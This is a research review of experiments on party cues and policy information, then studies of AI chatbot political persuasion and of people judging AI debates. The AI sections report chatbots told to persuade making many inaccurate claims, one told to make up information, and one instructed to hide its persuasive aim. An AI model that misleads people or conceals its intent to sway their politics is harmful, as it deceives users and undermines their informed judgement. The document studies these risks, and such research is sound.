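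### When partisans listen to the other side

The effect of polarization also depends on who is divided. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that news about a polarized public makes people's positions on issues more moderate because they dislike seeing society divided. The same coverage makes them more hostile to the other party. A debate that dwells on how bitterly voters disagree might therefore affect people differently from one that describes two united parties in Congress.

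A reader's purpose may matter too. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook studied support for an energy law. People interpreted the law less through their party when they were encouraged to form an accurate opinion, or when some members of both parties supported it. The second condition resembles the one in which Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found that strong arguments won. Consensus between the parties did not have this effect. A debate judge is usually told explicitly to find the better answer, which could help in the same way as encouraging accuracy. But Ferrari asked all his participants to think carefully, and most of the party cues still influenced them a good deal.

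A party label can also protect people from a misleading presentation. In a 2001 experiment listed in the *Online Appendix*, Druckman gave 464 undergraduates a well-known problem about a disease outbreak. People tend to choose one program when the outcomes are described as lives saved and another when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. Labeling the programs by party changed many students' choices, but it also cut the reversals caused by wording by 25 to 37 percent. A judge who pays some attention to party may be harder to fool with clever wording, but would also be harder to persuade with a good argument.

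*Updating amidst Disagreement* reports experiments in which partisans who knew their own party's view still took the other party's position into account, and in some cases became more moderate. This happened when they evaluated policy as a matter of degree. A debate judge who has to name a winner can't express such a small shift. A Republican judge who moves from strong to mild opposition to HB 593 has responded to the case for the bill but still decides against it.

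## On which issues and for which readers does the party cue weigh most?

Whether party outweighs substance can depend on the issue, even within the same experiment. Arceneaux showed this in January 2005 with an invented candidate for Congress, Kirk Watson. Half of the participants read about Watson's position on abortion, and the other half read whether he wanted the federal government or state and local governments to lead environmental protection. The articles varied whether Watson was a Democrat or a Republican and whether he took his party's usual position or the opposite one.

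On abortion, changing Watson's position moved people's desire to see him win by 28 percent of the scale, and changing his party moved it by 17 percent. On the environment, his position moved it by only 4 percent and his party by 27. Bullock calculated these figures for the *Online Appendix* from Arceneaux's data. Arceneaux's published coefficients give somewhat smaller effects, perhaps because Bullock analyzed a different set of respondents, but they also allow a breakdown by the reader's party:

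| | Effect of Watson's position | Effect of Watson's party |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion, Republican readers | 28% | 15% |
| Abortion, Democratic readers | 13% | 11% |
| Environment, Republican readers | 3% | 19% |
| Environment, Democratic readers | 4% | 15% |

Republicans rated a Democrat who opposed abortion at 3.1 on the five-point scale and a Republican who supported abortion rights at 2.6. On the environment, they put party first, rating a Republican who took the Democratic position at 3.3 and a Democrat who took the Republican position at 2.6.

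Arceneaux attributes this to a difference in how much the two issues matter to people. Americans have argued about abortion for decades, and most can tell at once whether they agree with a candidate on it. The environmental question is about means, so a reader who wants clean rivers still has to work out whether the federal government or the states would do more to clean them, and few people have a reason to try.

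But the two environmental positions were also closer together. Both versions of Watson wanted to protect the environment and disagreed only about who should do it. If one of them had promised to repeal the clean air laws, his position might have mattered far more. The 4 percent may therefore reflect the choice of positions as much as the issue.

### Saying who gains and who loses

In *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix proposed that people rely on the party when they can't tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. They tested this with a survey experiment on three policies, which they describe in an article for the LSE. Democrats had trouble telling whether a sales tax or an income tax was more liberal, and Republicans had similar trouble with a preschool funding proposal. Both groups could easily see that raising unemployment benefits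 was liberal and cutting them was conservative.

Party cues had less influence on unemployment benefits than on policies that people found hard to place politically. On those policies, people took whichever side their party took until they learned more. Information had the most effect relative to the cue when it established a policy's political direction by identifying the values at stake and the groups that would gain or lose. For example, Democrats stopped following their party on sales taxes once they learned that these taxes are regressive, and Republicans stopped following theirs on preschool after learning how the policy related to values and group interests.

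People have trouble telling which party would sponsor the tax proposal. When Robison later asked people who saw no party cue which party had probably sponsored a similar proposal, only 58 percent named the Republicans for the conservative version, and 57 percent named the Democrats for the liberal one.

The Bayesian reader from earlier sections behaves in much the same way. Suppose that on an unfamiliar policy her starting guess has a precision of 1, while on a familiar one she knows her own mind and it has a precision of 4. The party cue has a precision of 1, and so does a description of the policy:

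| | Effect of reversing the cue, no description | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar policy | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Familiar policy | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

The party cue has more influence on judgments of the unfamiliar policy, but the policy description also reduces that influence more. For the familiar policy, the description makes little difference. This could be why Tappin and McKay found that the effect of policy information varied by issue.

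Telling people who gains and who loses from a policy may also act as a cue. A Republican who learns that business groups oppose a preschool program and teachers' unions support it learns something about its likely effects, but also which side people like her are on. If she then abandons her party's position, she may be following another group instead of her party.

A second complication is *pretreatment*, meaning that people may already know where the parties stand before an experiment tells them. This may also have affected the drilling and DREAM Act experiments. Slothuus calls the experimental evidence on party cues "mixed at best" and examines pretreatment as a possible reason. A small cue effect on a familiar issue shows only that reminding people of the party's position adds little, since the party could have shaped their opinions years earlier.

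The weight of the party cue also varies across foreign policy issues. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) compared messages from different experts on several international issues. On some issues, any expert could shift opinion, including one from the opposing party, while on others only messages linked to a party had an effect.

### Caring about the issue

Arceneaux treated abortion as important to everyone and environmental federalism as important to almost no one. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, instead asked 978 Americans how much they cared about each of 20 issues a few weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. After the election, the same people gave their opinions on a policy in each area. Some questions mentioned that President Trump had taken a liberal position on the policy, some that he had taken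 a conservative one, and some didn't mention him. Trump had contradicted himself enough that either claim was believable.

The results for Republicans depended on the direction of the cue:

| | Cares "not at all" | Cares "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Trump takes the liberal side | 16% toward the liberal side | 11% toward the liberal side |
| Trump takes the conservative side | 3% toward the conservative side | 9% toward the conservative side |

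Caring about an issue made Republicans about a third less responsive to Trump when he departed from the party's usual position, and about three times as responsive when he stuck to it. This may be because people who care about an issue know what their party usually stands for and trust a cue more when it fits. The result doesn't fit the idea that their opinions are too firm for any cue to move. In the Bayesian model, a committed conservative should hardly respond to a conservative cue, because she already holds that position.

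Even Republicans who cared very much about an issue moved 11 percent of the scale in a liberal direction because Trump had taken a liberal position. They read no arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good argument against his position would have stopped them.

The figures in the left-hand column are uncertain because people said they cared "not at all" in only 3 percent of cases, so the estimates come mostly from a straight line fitted to the other responses. Barber and Pope also can't separate loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the Republican Party, and they had no Democratic leader whose positions were equally hard to pin down.

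They found no effect when they replaced each person's own rating with the public's average rating of the issue. About 70 percent of the variation in importance was between issues for the same person, and people disagreed about which issues were important. Calling abortion a high-importance issue and the environment a low-importance one, as Arceneaux did, may therefore hide large differences between readers, some of whom care most about environmental federalism.

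### When the party seems bought

Robison's experiments on lobbying show how far the party cue depends on trust in the party's motives. Participants read a news article or an excerpt with arguments for and against a proposal. The first experiment (1,013 people) was about handing air traffic control to a private nonprofit, and the second and third (1,582 and 2,460 people) were about state taxes. Some people saw the arguments attributed to "supporters" and "opponents". Others learned that their party was in favor and the other party against, and some of these also read that lobbyists or donors had influenced their party's position.

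Across the three experiments, the party cue raised support by about 8 percent of the scale, and the accusation cut this effect roughly in half. Everyone had read a short, balanced set of arguments, but as in Kam's experiment, this did not cancel the cue.

The accusation contained no information about what the policy would do. In the third experiment, support fell among readers who saw it, even though they were still nearly as optimistic about the policy's economic effects as those who had seen the cue alone.

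Robison also varied who had done the lobbying. Lobbying by companies reduced the cue's effect on Republicans by 12 percent of the scale, compared with 8 percent for labor unions and a statistically insignificant 3 percent for "interest groups". Among Democrats, all three reduced it by 4 to 6 percent. If voters use their party as a guide to their own interests, Republicans should have worried less about lobbying by companies, which they trust more than Democrats do. Robison concludes that people partly object to being used, whether or not the policy would suit them.

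But in a fourth experiment, in September 2020, Robison repeated the second with 1,027 people, and the cue raised support by 12 percent without the accusation and 10 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. He suggests that the presidential campaign had made people more defensive of their party or more familiar with its tax policies. With all four experiments combined, the accusation still halves the cue's effect. The accusation may weaken the cue most on obscure issues outside election season, but that is a guess based on one failed replication.

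### Vaccines and masks

Most of these experiments used invented bills or policies that few people were discussing. COVID-19 was a test on an issue that nobody could ignore. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, report ten experiments with 85,191 survey responses, collected between 2020 and 2022. The table shows the main results as changes in the percentage of people who said they were likely to get a vaccine or booster, or who supported a mask rule:

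| Message | People in the experiment | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses the vaccine, October 2020 | 14,946 | −9.2 |
| Anthony Fauci endorses it, October 2020 | 14,946 | +5.5 |
| Biden endorses it, spring 2021 | 7,249 unvaccinated | −9.7 |
| Obama endorses it, spring 2021 | 7,249 unvaccinated | −10.9 |
| The rule follows CDC advice, June 2021 | 30,857 | +6.0 |
| The rule follows CDC advice, September 2021 | 33,088 | +1.5 |
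| Facts on how contagious the virus is | 8,710 unvaccinated | −1.0 (not significant) |
| A doctor stresses the Delta variant | 8,710 unvaccinated | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Winter surge and booster facts, for adults | 10,700 without a booster | +8.3 |
| The same facts, for children's boosters | 1,628 parents | +16.2 |
| The same facts, for children's first vaccine | 1,715 parents | +5.7 (not significant) |

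In October 2020, Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement from Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised willingness without a clear partisan split. By the following spring, endorsements from Biden and Obama were lowering willingness even among unvaccinated Democrats. Baxter-King and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated had weak ties to the party, or that an endorsement made them suspicious of the vaccine.

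Democrats and Republicans did not detectably differ in how they responded to factual information in these experiments, but the information clearly helped in only two of the five tests. Both involved boosters, so the information reached people who had already accepted a vaccine for themselves or their children. The evidence that the parties responded alike is also imprecise, because in two of the five tests Baxter-King and colleagues couldn't rule out a difference of more than ten points between them.

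These results are better evidence about who should deliver a message than about whether substance outweighs party. In the mask experiments, the researchers only added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers, which is an agency's endorsement and gives no facts about masks. Deciding whether to get a vaccine also differs from judging a bill, and people who had refused vaccination for months were an unusual group.

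Only one of the experiments, run in October 2020, varied both the endorsements and whether participants read an argument. The argument was a single sentence saying that the vaccine would help protect other people, and half of the participants read it. The endorsements had about the same effect with or without this sentence, though a longer argument might have weakened them.

### Solar geoengineering

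Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with small particles in the upper atmosphere. Few Americans know much about it, and the parties have not yet taken clear sides. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) showed messages about the technology to 2,123 registered voters. Each message came from a Democratic or Republican researcher or podcaster, and presented the technology as an addition to cutting emissions, a replacement for cutting them, or a temptation to stop.

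The messenger's party mattered more than the framing, as the title suggests, but it didn't matter much:

| Scale of 0 to 10 | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 |
| Democrats' trust in the messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 |
| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 |

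Readers trusted a messenger from their own party more by over a point, but their support for the technology was only about 0.4 points higher, or 4 percent of the scale. Democrats were about two points more favorable than Republicans whoever the messenger was. Using trust in a messenger to measure the messenger's influence on policy views would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

The frames competed only weakly with the party cue because they changed the emphasis and left the facts about the technology much the same, so the experiment doesn't show that party outweighs evidence. Magistro and colleagues then added a serious new fact, that stopping geoengineering suddenly could cause rapid warming. Republicans' support was 3.48 after this message, 0.28 points lower than the 3.76 when they read about the technology as an addition to cutting emissions. That drop is about three quarters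 as large as the effect of the messenger's party, but some of it could be due to the order, because everyone saw this message last.

The party cue was also weaker than a party endorsement, because a Republican podcaster who discusses a technology doesn't tell people where the Republican Party stands. If the parties take sides on geoengineering, the effect could grow well beyond 0.4 points.

### Readers who follow politics

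Political awareness makes people less dependent on the party cue only under some conditions, and it seems to do so when they also have a reason to care about the issue. In Arceneaux's experiment, the least aware Democrats rated a Democratic candidate no lower for opposing abortion, but moderately and highly aware Democrats did. Nearly all Republicans, regardless of awareness, rated a Republican candidate lower for supporting abortion rights. On environmental federalism, awareness made almost no difference in either party.

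The party cue can also mislead people, especially those interested in politics. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, used a 2006 survey to see whether people knew how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator had voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong when the senator had broken with it. They knew how Democrats or Republicans usually vote and assumed that their own senator had voted the same way.

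Less attentive people can also give party too little weight. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* asked members of the public and state legislators to judge how members of Congress had voted, based on short profiles. Each profile gave the member's party, which was the only useful clue, and a varying number of useless ones. Even the most attentive members of the public did much worse than the legislators, who were less likely to give weight to the useless clues.

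### Democrats and Republicans

Neither party's voters follow cues more than the other's in general. The geoengineering messengers had almost the same effect on both, and the four preregistered experiments described earlier mostly found similar responses among liberals and conservatives. The differences depend on the issue. In Arceneaux's study, abortion mattered more to Republicans. In Chong and Mullinix's, party cues swayed Democrats more on taxes and Republicans more on preschool. In Bullock's, Medicaid divided Republicans but not Democrats.

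Republicans and Democrats may differ more in why they stop following a party cue. In Robison's third experiment, the lobbying accusation made Republicans less confident that the tax change would have good results, while Democrats turned against the tax change without changing their view of its results. Robison found this in an exploratory analysis and treats it as a lead for further research.

### Outside the United States

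Nearly all of this evidence comes from the US, which has two parties with well-known positions. A party label may give voters less information in a country with many parties, or with coalitions that change after each election. Merolla, Stephenson and Zechmeister found that reliance on party cues varied with people's trust, the complexity of the issue and the party giving the cue. They warn against applying general claims about party labels from one country to another.

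Cues can still be strong in a multiparty system. The *Online Appendix* lists a 2010 experiment by Slothuus and Claes de Vreese with 925 Danish adults, in which party cues moved support for privatizing home care for older people by 13 percent of the scale and support for a trade agreement by 20 percent. Both effects are larger than the 9 to 11 percent that Bullock found in the US. But the Danish articles covered different issues and had only one paragraph on the policy, compared with Bullock's ten, so the comparison doesn't show that Danes follow their parties more closely.

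### Conditions that favor the cue or the substance

The table lists the conditions with the most direct evidence. No more than a handful of experiments support any one of them, and no experiment has varied them all on the same issue.

| | Favors the party cue | Favors the substance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the policy | Hard to tell which side is liberal | Obvious, or the text says who gains and loses | Chong and Mullinix, three policies |
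| Type of question | Technical dispute about means | Long-running dispute about ends | Arceneaux, two issues |
| Reader's concern | Cares little, or the party takes its usual side | Cares a lot and the party takes an unusual side | Barber and Pope, Republicans only |
| Party's motives | No sign of self-interest | Lobbyists or donors seem to have influenced the party | Robison, three of four experiments |
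| Reader's awareness | Low | High, if the issue also matters to the reader | Arceneaux, mainly Democrats on abortion |

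## How far does information supplied by AI move political opinions?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a sentence, a few paragraphs or a news story. A language model can supply dozens of factual claims in ten minutes and answer objections as they come up. Several large experiments have measured how much such conversations change political opinions, and a few have also attached a political label to the AI.

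### Eight ways to argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. In between, most had a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues on subjects such as health care, immigration and taxation.

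The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Party cues moved Americans about as much in the larger experiments described earlier, by roughly 8 to 11 percent. The comparison is loose, because the countries and issues differ and nobody varied a party cue in the British experiments.

The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions, including to present facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing. With a plain instruction only to be as persuasive as possible, the AI moved opinion by 8.3 points. It moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, when instructed to present facts and evidence. Appealing to moral values and listening first were both less effective than the plain instruction.

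To measure *information density*, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87). A claim could describe a policy's provisions or give evidence for supporting it, so the measure combines policy content with argument.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Information density explained 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness across all the versions of the AI tested, and 75 percent among models that companies had already refined for public use.

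These percentages describe why some versions persuaded more than others. They don't measure how much of the total effect came from information. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 points each would account for only 1.7 of the 9.4 points. The most persuasive versions made 22.1 claims and moved opinion by 15.9 points. Their 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. The number of claims may therefore explain most of the gap between the average conversation and the most persuasive versions, but a conversation with few claims would still have some effect.

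### Is information the cause?

The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An AI that tries to use more evidence may also write longer replies or sound more certain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the amount of information directly. The AI in that study normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. In one condition, it had to match about the length and speed of elite human debaters, with 55-word replies after a 92-second delay.

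The limit cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points, from about 14 to just under 10. This comes close to the comparison of short and long accounts that Bullock's review lacked, and it supports the idea that more information has a larger effect. But removing two thirds of the claims reduced the effect by only about 30 percent. The slower pace also gave people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

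Reading a debate also differs from taking part in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message from the AI moved opinion by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive. That could be because the AI responded to each person or because people read more text.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found no general advantage for the information instruction. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on two US issues: a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Some participants talked with an AI that had the same information instruction as in the British study, and others with one that had a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows how much each version raised the percentage of people who took the AI's side, compared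 with a group that had no such conversation:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instruction increased the effect of both Claude models and Grok, but by no more than about three points, which is within the margin of error. The largest change was in GPT-5, whose effect fell by nearly half when it had to rely on information.

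Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts by having a language model rate each conversation on ten strategies. The use of explicit sources and numbers had no association with how far people's opinions moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain instruction. However, an AI may suggest contacting a representative only once the person has begun to agree, so the suggestion could result from persuasion rather than cause it.

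The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Even with the plain instruction, an AI may give people plenty of facts, and the typical chatbot in these experiments wrote more than 600 words. Chen and colleagues therefore showed that telling a capable model to concentrate on evidence doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, but they didn't compare conversations containing a lot of information with conversations containing little. Their results also cover only two issues, both familiar to most Americans.

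### More claims, less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the AI's claims were mostly accurate, according to a second model that checked them by searching the web. Accuracy fell when the AI was instructed to use more information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. In the most persuasive conversations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

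The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model that produces many facts runs short of true ones.

People were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with the actual share of inaccurate claims (0.05). Checking each claim would not fully solve the problem, because an argument made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out.

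In all of these conversations, the only person who could correct the AI was the one it was trying to persuade, who usually knew less about the subject. In an AI debate, the opponent can correct the AI and make just as many claims, so the advantage of making more claims may largely disappear. The effects of 9 to 14 points came from an unopposed AI, so they probably overstate how far either debater would move a judge.

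### Telling people that the AI favors the other party

Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views from an AI than from a person, partly because they believed the AI was unbiased and wasn't trying to persuade them. A partisan label could remove that advantage.

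*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how far ChatGPT could shift the opinions of 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

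Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal skew that might bias its answers, and some Democrats read the same about a right-wing skew. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction, and a control group read nothing.

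In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. The stronger warning had a larger effect on the share of people who completely gave up the belief, which was 34 percent in the control group and 22 percent after the warning. The warning that named no partisan direction had no detectable effect, so people were reacting to the other party's supposed influence rather than to the general idea that AI can be wrong.

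The stronger warning may have reduced the conversation's effect by more than 28 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed at least moderately with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation. Every group had the conversation, so the experiment can't show how many. If a quarter of the 1.20-point drop would have happened anyway, the conversation caused 0.90 points of it, and the stronger warning removed 38 percent of that effect.

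Participants who read the stronger warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. This fits the loyalty theory, in which partisans work harder to find objections to the other side. But a person who simply wanted the truth would also have reason to question a biased source more closely.

Information about an AI's purpose and instructions can matter more than information about its politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The experiment used 60 issues on which AI had been especially persuasive in the 2025 experiments. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew it was an AI, so the label added no new information.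 When people also saw that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them, along with its actual instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

A debate judge knows from the start that each AI is trying to win, so the 6.3 points may be the better guide to how a judge would respond. However, the instructions people saw included an order to hide the goal of persuading them. That order may have caused much of the distrust, and a debater doesn't need to hide that goal.

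### Why a biased speaker differs from a party endorsement

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the nearest available test of a partisan label against a sustained argument from an AI. However, participants learned which side the AI supposedly favored, not whether their own party supported rent control, so the label was not a party cue in the sense used here. The warning also reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party, which suggests that it made people trust the AI less without informing them of their party's view.

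The Bayesian reader from earlier sections shows why the two kinds of label can have different effects. Her starting guess is 4 and the AI's argument points to 6, each with a precision of 1. Suppose that a warning about bias halves the precision of the argument, while an endorsement adds a separate piece of evidence, also with a precision of 1, that points to 2:

| | Without the argument | With the argument | Effect of the argument |
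|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning that the AI is biased | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Her party opposes the policy | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The warning makes the argument less persuasive to a reader. Her party's opposition doesn't change the argument's effect, but it lowers her final opinion by more than the warning does. This would reconcile DiGiuseppe and Robison's result with the additive pattern that Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found. It also means that the 28 percent reduction can't be used to estimate how a party endorsement would change the effect of an AI's argument.

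### Chatbots that speak for a party

No published experiment appears to vary both a party's endorsement of a policy and a sustained AI argument about it. In experiments on elections, voters already know which party a candidate belongs to. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe one in which a chatbot talked with likely Trump voters for about six minutes and moved them 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. That is well below the effects on British policy issues, perhaps because party loyalty made people harder to persuade. But the experiment could not test this explanation, because it could not remove the candidates' parties, and opinions about a famous candidate may be hard to move for other reasons.

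In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and position independently. They asked 1,983 American partisans to choose an issue and write down their view of it. Each person then discussed the issue with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations changed how people felt about the two parties. For example, people whose chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them felt warmer toward that party immediately afterward.

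Participants' own positions hardly differed between the four groups. The effect of disagreement was also about the same whether the chatbot spoke for the person's own party or the other one, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 3 points on a 100-point scale. But a disagreeing chatbot had no detectable effect on people's positions, so there was little persuasion for a label to weaken, and the result is weak evidence that party labels don't matter when an AI makes the argument. The participants had picked issues they cared about and had just put their views in writing, and about a quarter of them did not correctly identify the chatbot's position. The label also described a single speaker, who might disagree with the rest of the party.

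## What have human judges done with AI debate transcripts?

Most experiments in which people judged AI debates have used factual questions, and debate usually made the judges more accurate. The gain was large when judges had no opinion about the subject and much smaller when they did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported a large gain in accuracy from debate. They had 21 people judge debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judges picked the right one of two answers 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent after consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text, so judges knew which ones were genuine. The judges had also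 never seen the story, so they had no earlier beliefs about it to give up.

### Judges with opposing views of COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. From 650 Americans, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. Both debaters could cite web pages, some accurate and some not, but the judge had to decide from the arguments alone.

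After quality checks, 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | +6.9 |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | +7.0 |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4 | 55.9 | −7.5 |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 59.3 | 64.3 | +5.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in each group, and from 63.2 to 70.1 percent overall. The smaller figure for skeptics in the article's abstract, 4.7 points, is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (69.0 percent) and after consultancy (64.3 percent), and it was not statistically significant. The same gap for mainstream judges was 15.2 points, but it was that large only because consultancy made them less accurate.

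When a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one gave it up in about half of the sessions. In debates, judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 12 to 20 percent of sessions, depending on their initial confidence. This supports the suspicion that experiments with an unopposed chatbot overstate how far either side of a debate would move a judge.

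Debate corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers that judges had held with low confidence, but only 33 percent of those held with high confidence.

Some of debate's 10-point overall advantage over consultancy may come from the debate judges being better or more practiced. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on comparing the two formats, but it was measured only among these fairly careful judges.

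### Did the judges' politics matter?

Rahman and colleagues used regressions to test whether judges' beliefs about COVID-19 predicted their accuracy. In debates, mainstream judges' odds of being right were 1.10 times those of skeptics (95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). If skeptics are right 69 percent of the time, that interval puts mainstream judges' accuracy between roughly 61 and 79 percent, so there could be a substantial gap in either direction. In consultancy, the odds ratio was 0.70 (0.42 to 1.10). The test of whether beliefs mattered more in consultancy than in debate was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

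Political stance appears only in the consultancy regression, as a control with three categories (conservative, liberal and moderate), and the article doesn't report its effect. For debates, the researchers instead controlled for the type of place where the judge lived, partly because a stepwise selection procedure favored it. This is weak evidence that politics predicted little, because there were only 51 judges. The results can't show whether liberals and conservatives judged the debates differently.

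The equal gains are weak evidence that debate works on partisans, because the two groups had little disagreement to overcome. They were only about two points apart before the debates began. Views of COVID-19 tend to follow party lines in the US, but the groups' broad views of the pandemic seem to have had little bearing on most of the claims, one of which was that flying had helped bats evolve protection against viruses.

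### Judges who started with the wrong idea

In 2026, Carro and colleagues chose questions on which an earlier belief did matter. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, a participant might first say whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The next question asked whether the US government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The second account is false, but people who think such aircraft never existed are more likely to pick it. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

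In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who questioned a consultant, it slipped from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. The debate group's low starting point probably exaggerates its gain, however. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it, and they started near 50 percent:

| | People | Right before | Right after |
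|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the gain in the main experiment was statistically significant on its own. Across the three debate groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. Fifty-eight people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. A gain of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because with only 80 people, a 10-point difference in final accuracy could have been luck.

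Dividing the same 324 people by their general belief shows how much influence that belief kept:

| General belief about the topic | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| True (181 people) | 65% | 70% |
| False (143 people) | 28% | 44% |
| Difference | 37 points | 26 points |

Debate weakened the influence of the earlier belief by nearly 30 percent but did not cancel it. Consultancy left it about the same, with a difference of 23 points before and 24 after. A party cue might be harder to weaken, because few people feel any group loyalty to a belief about aircraft.

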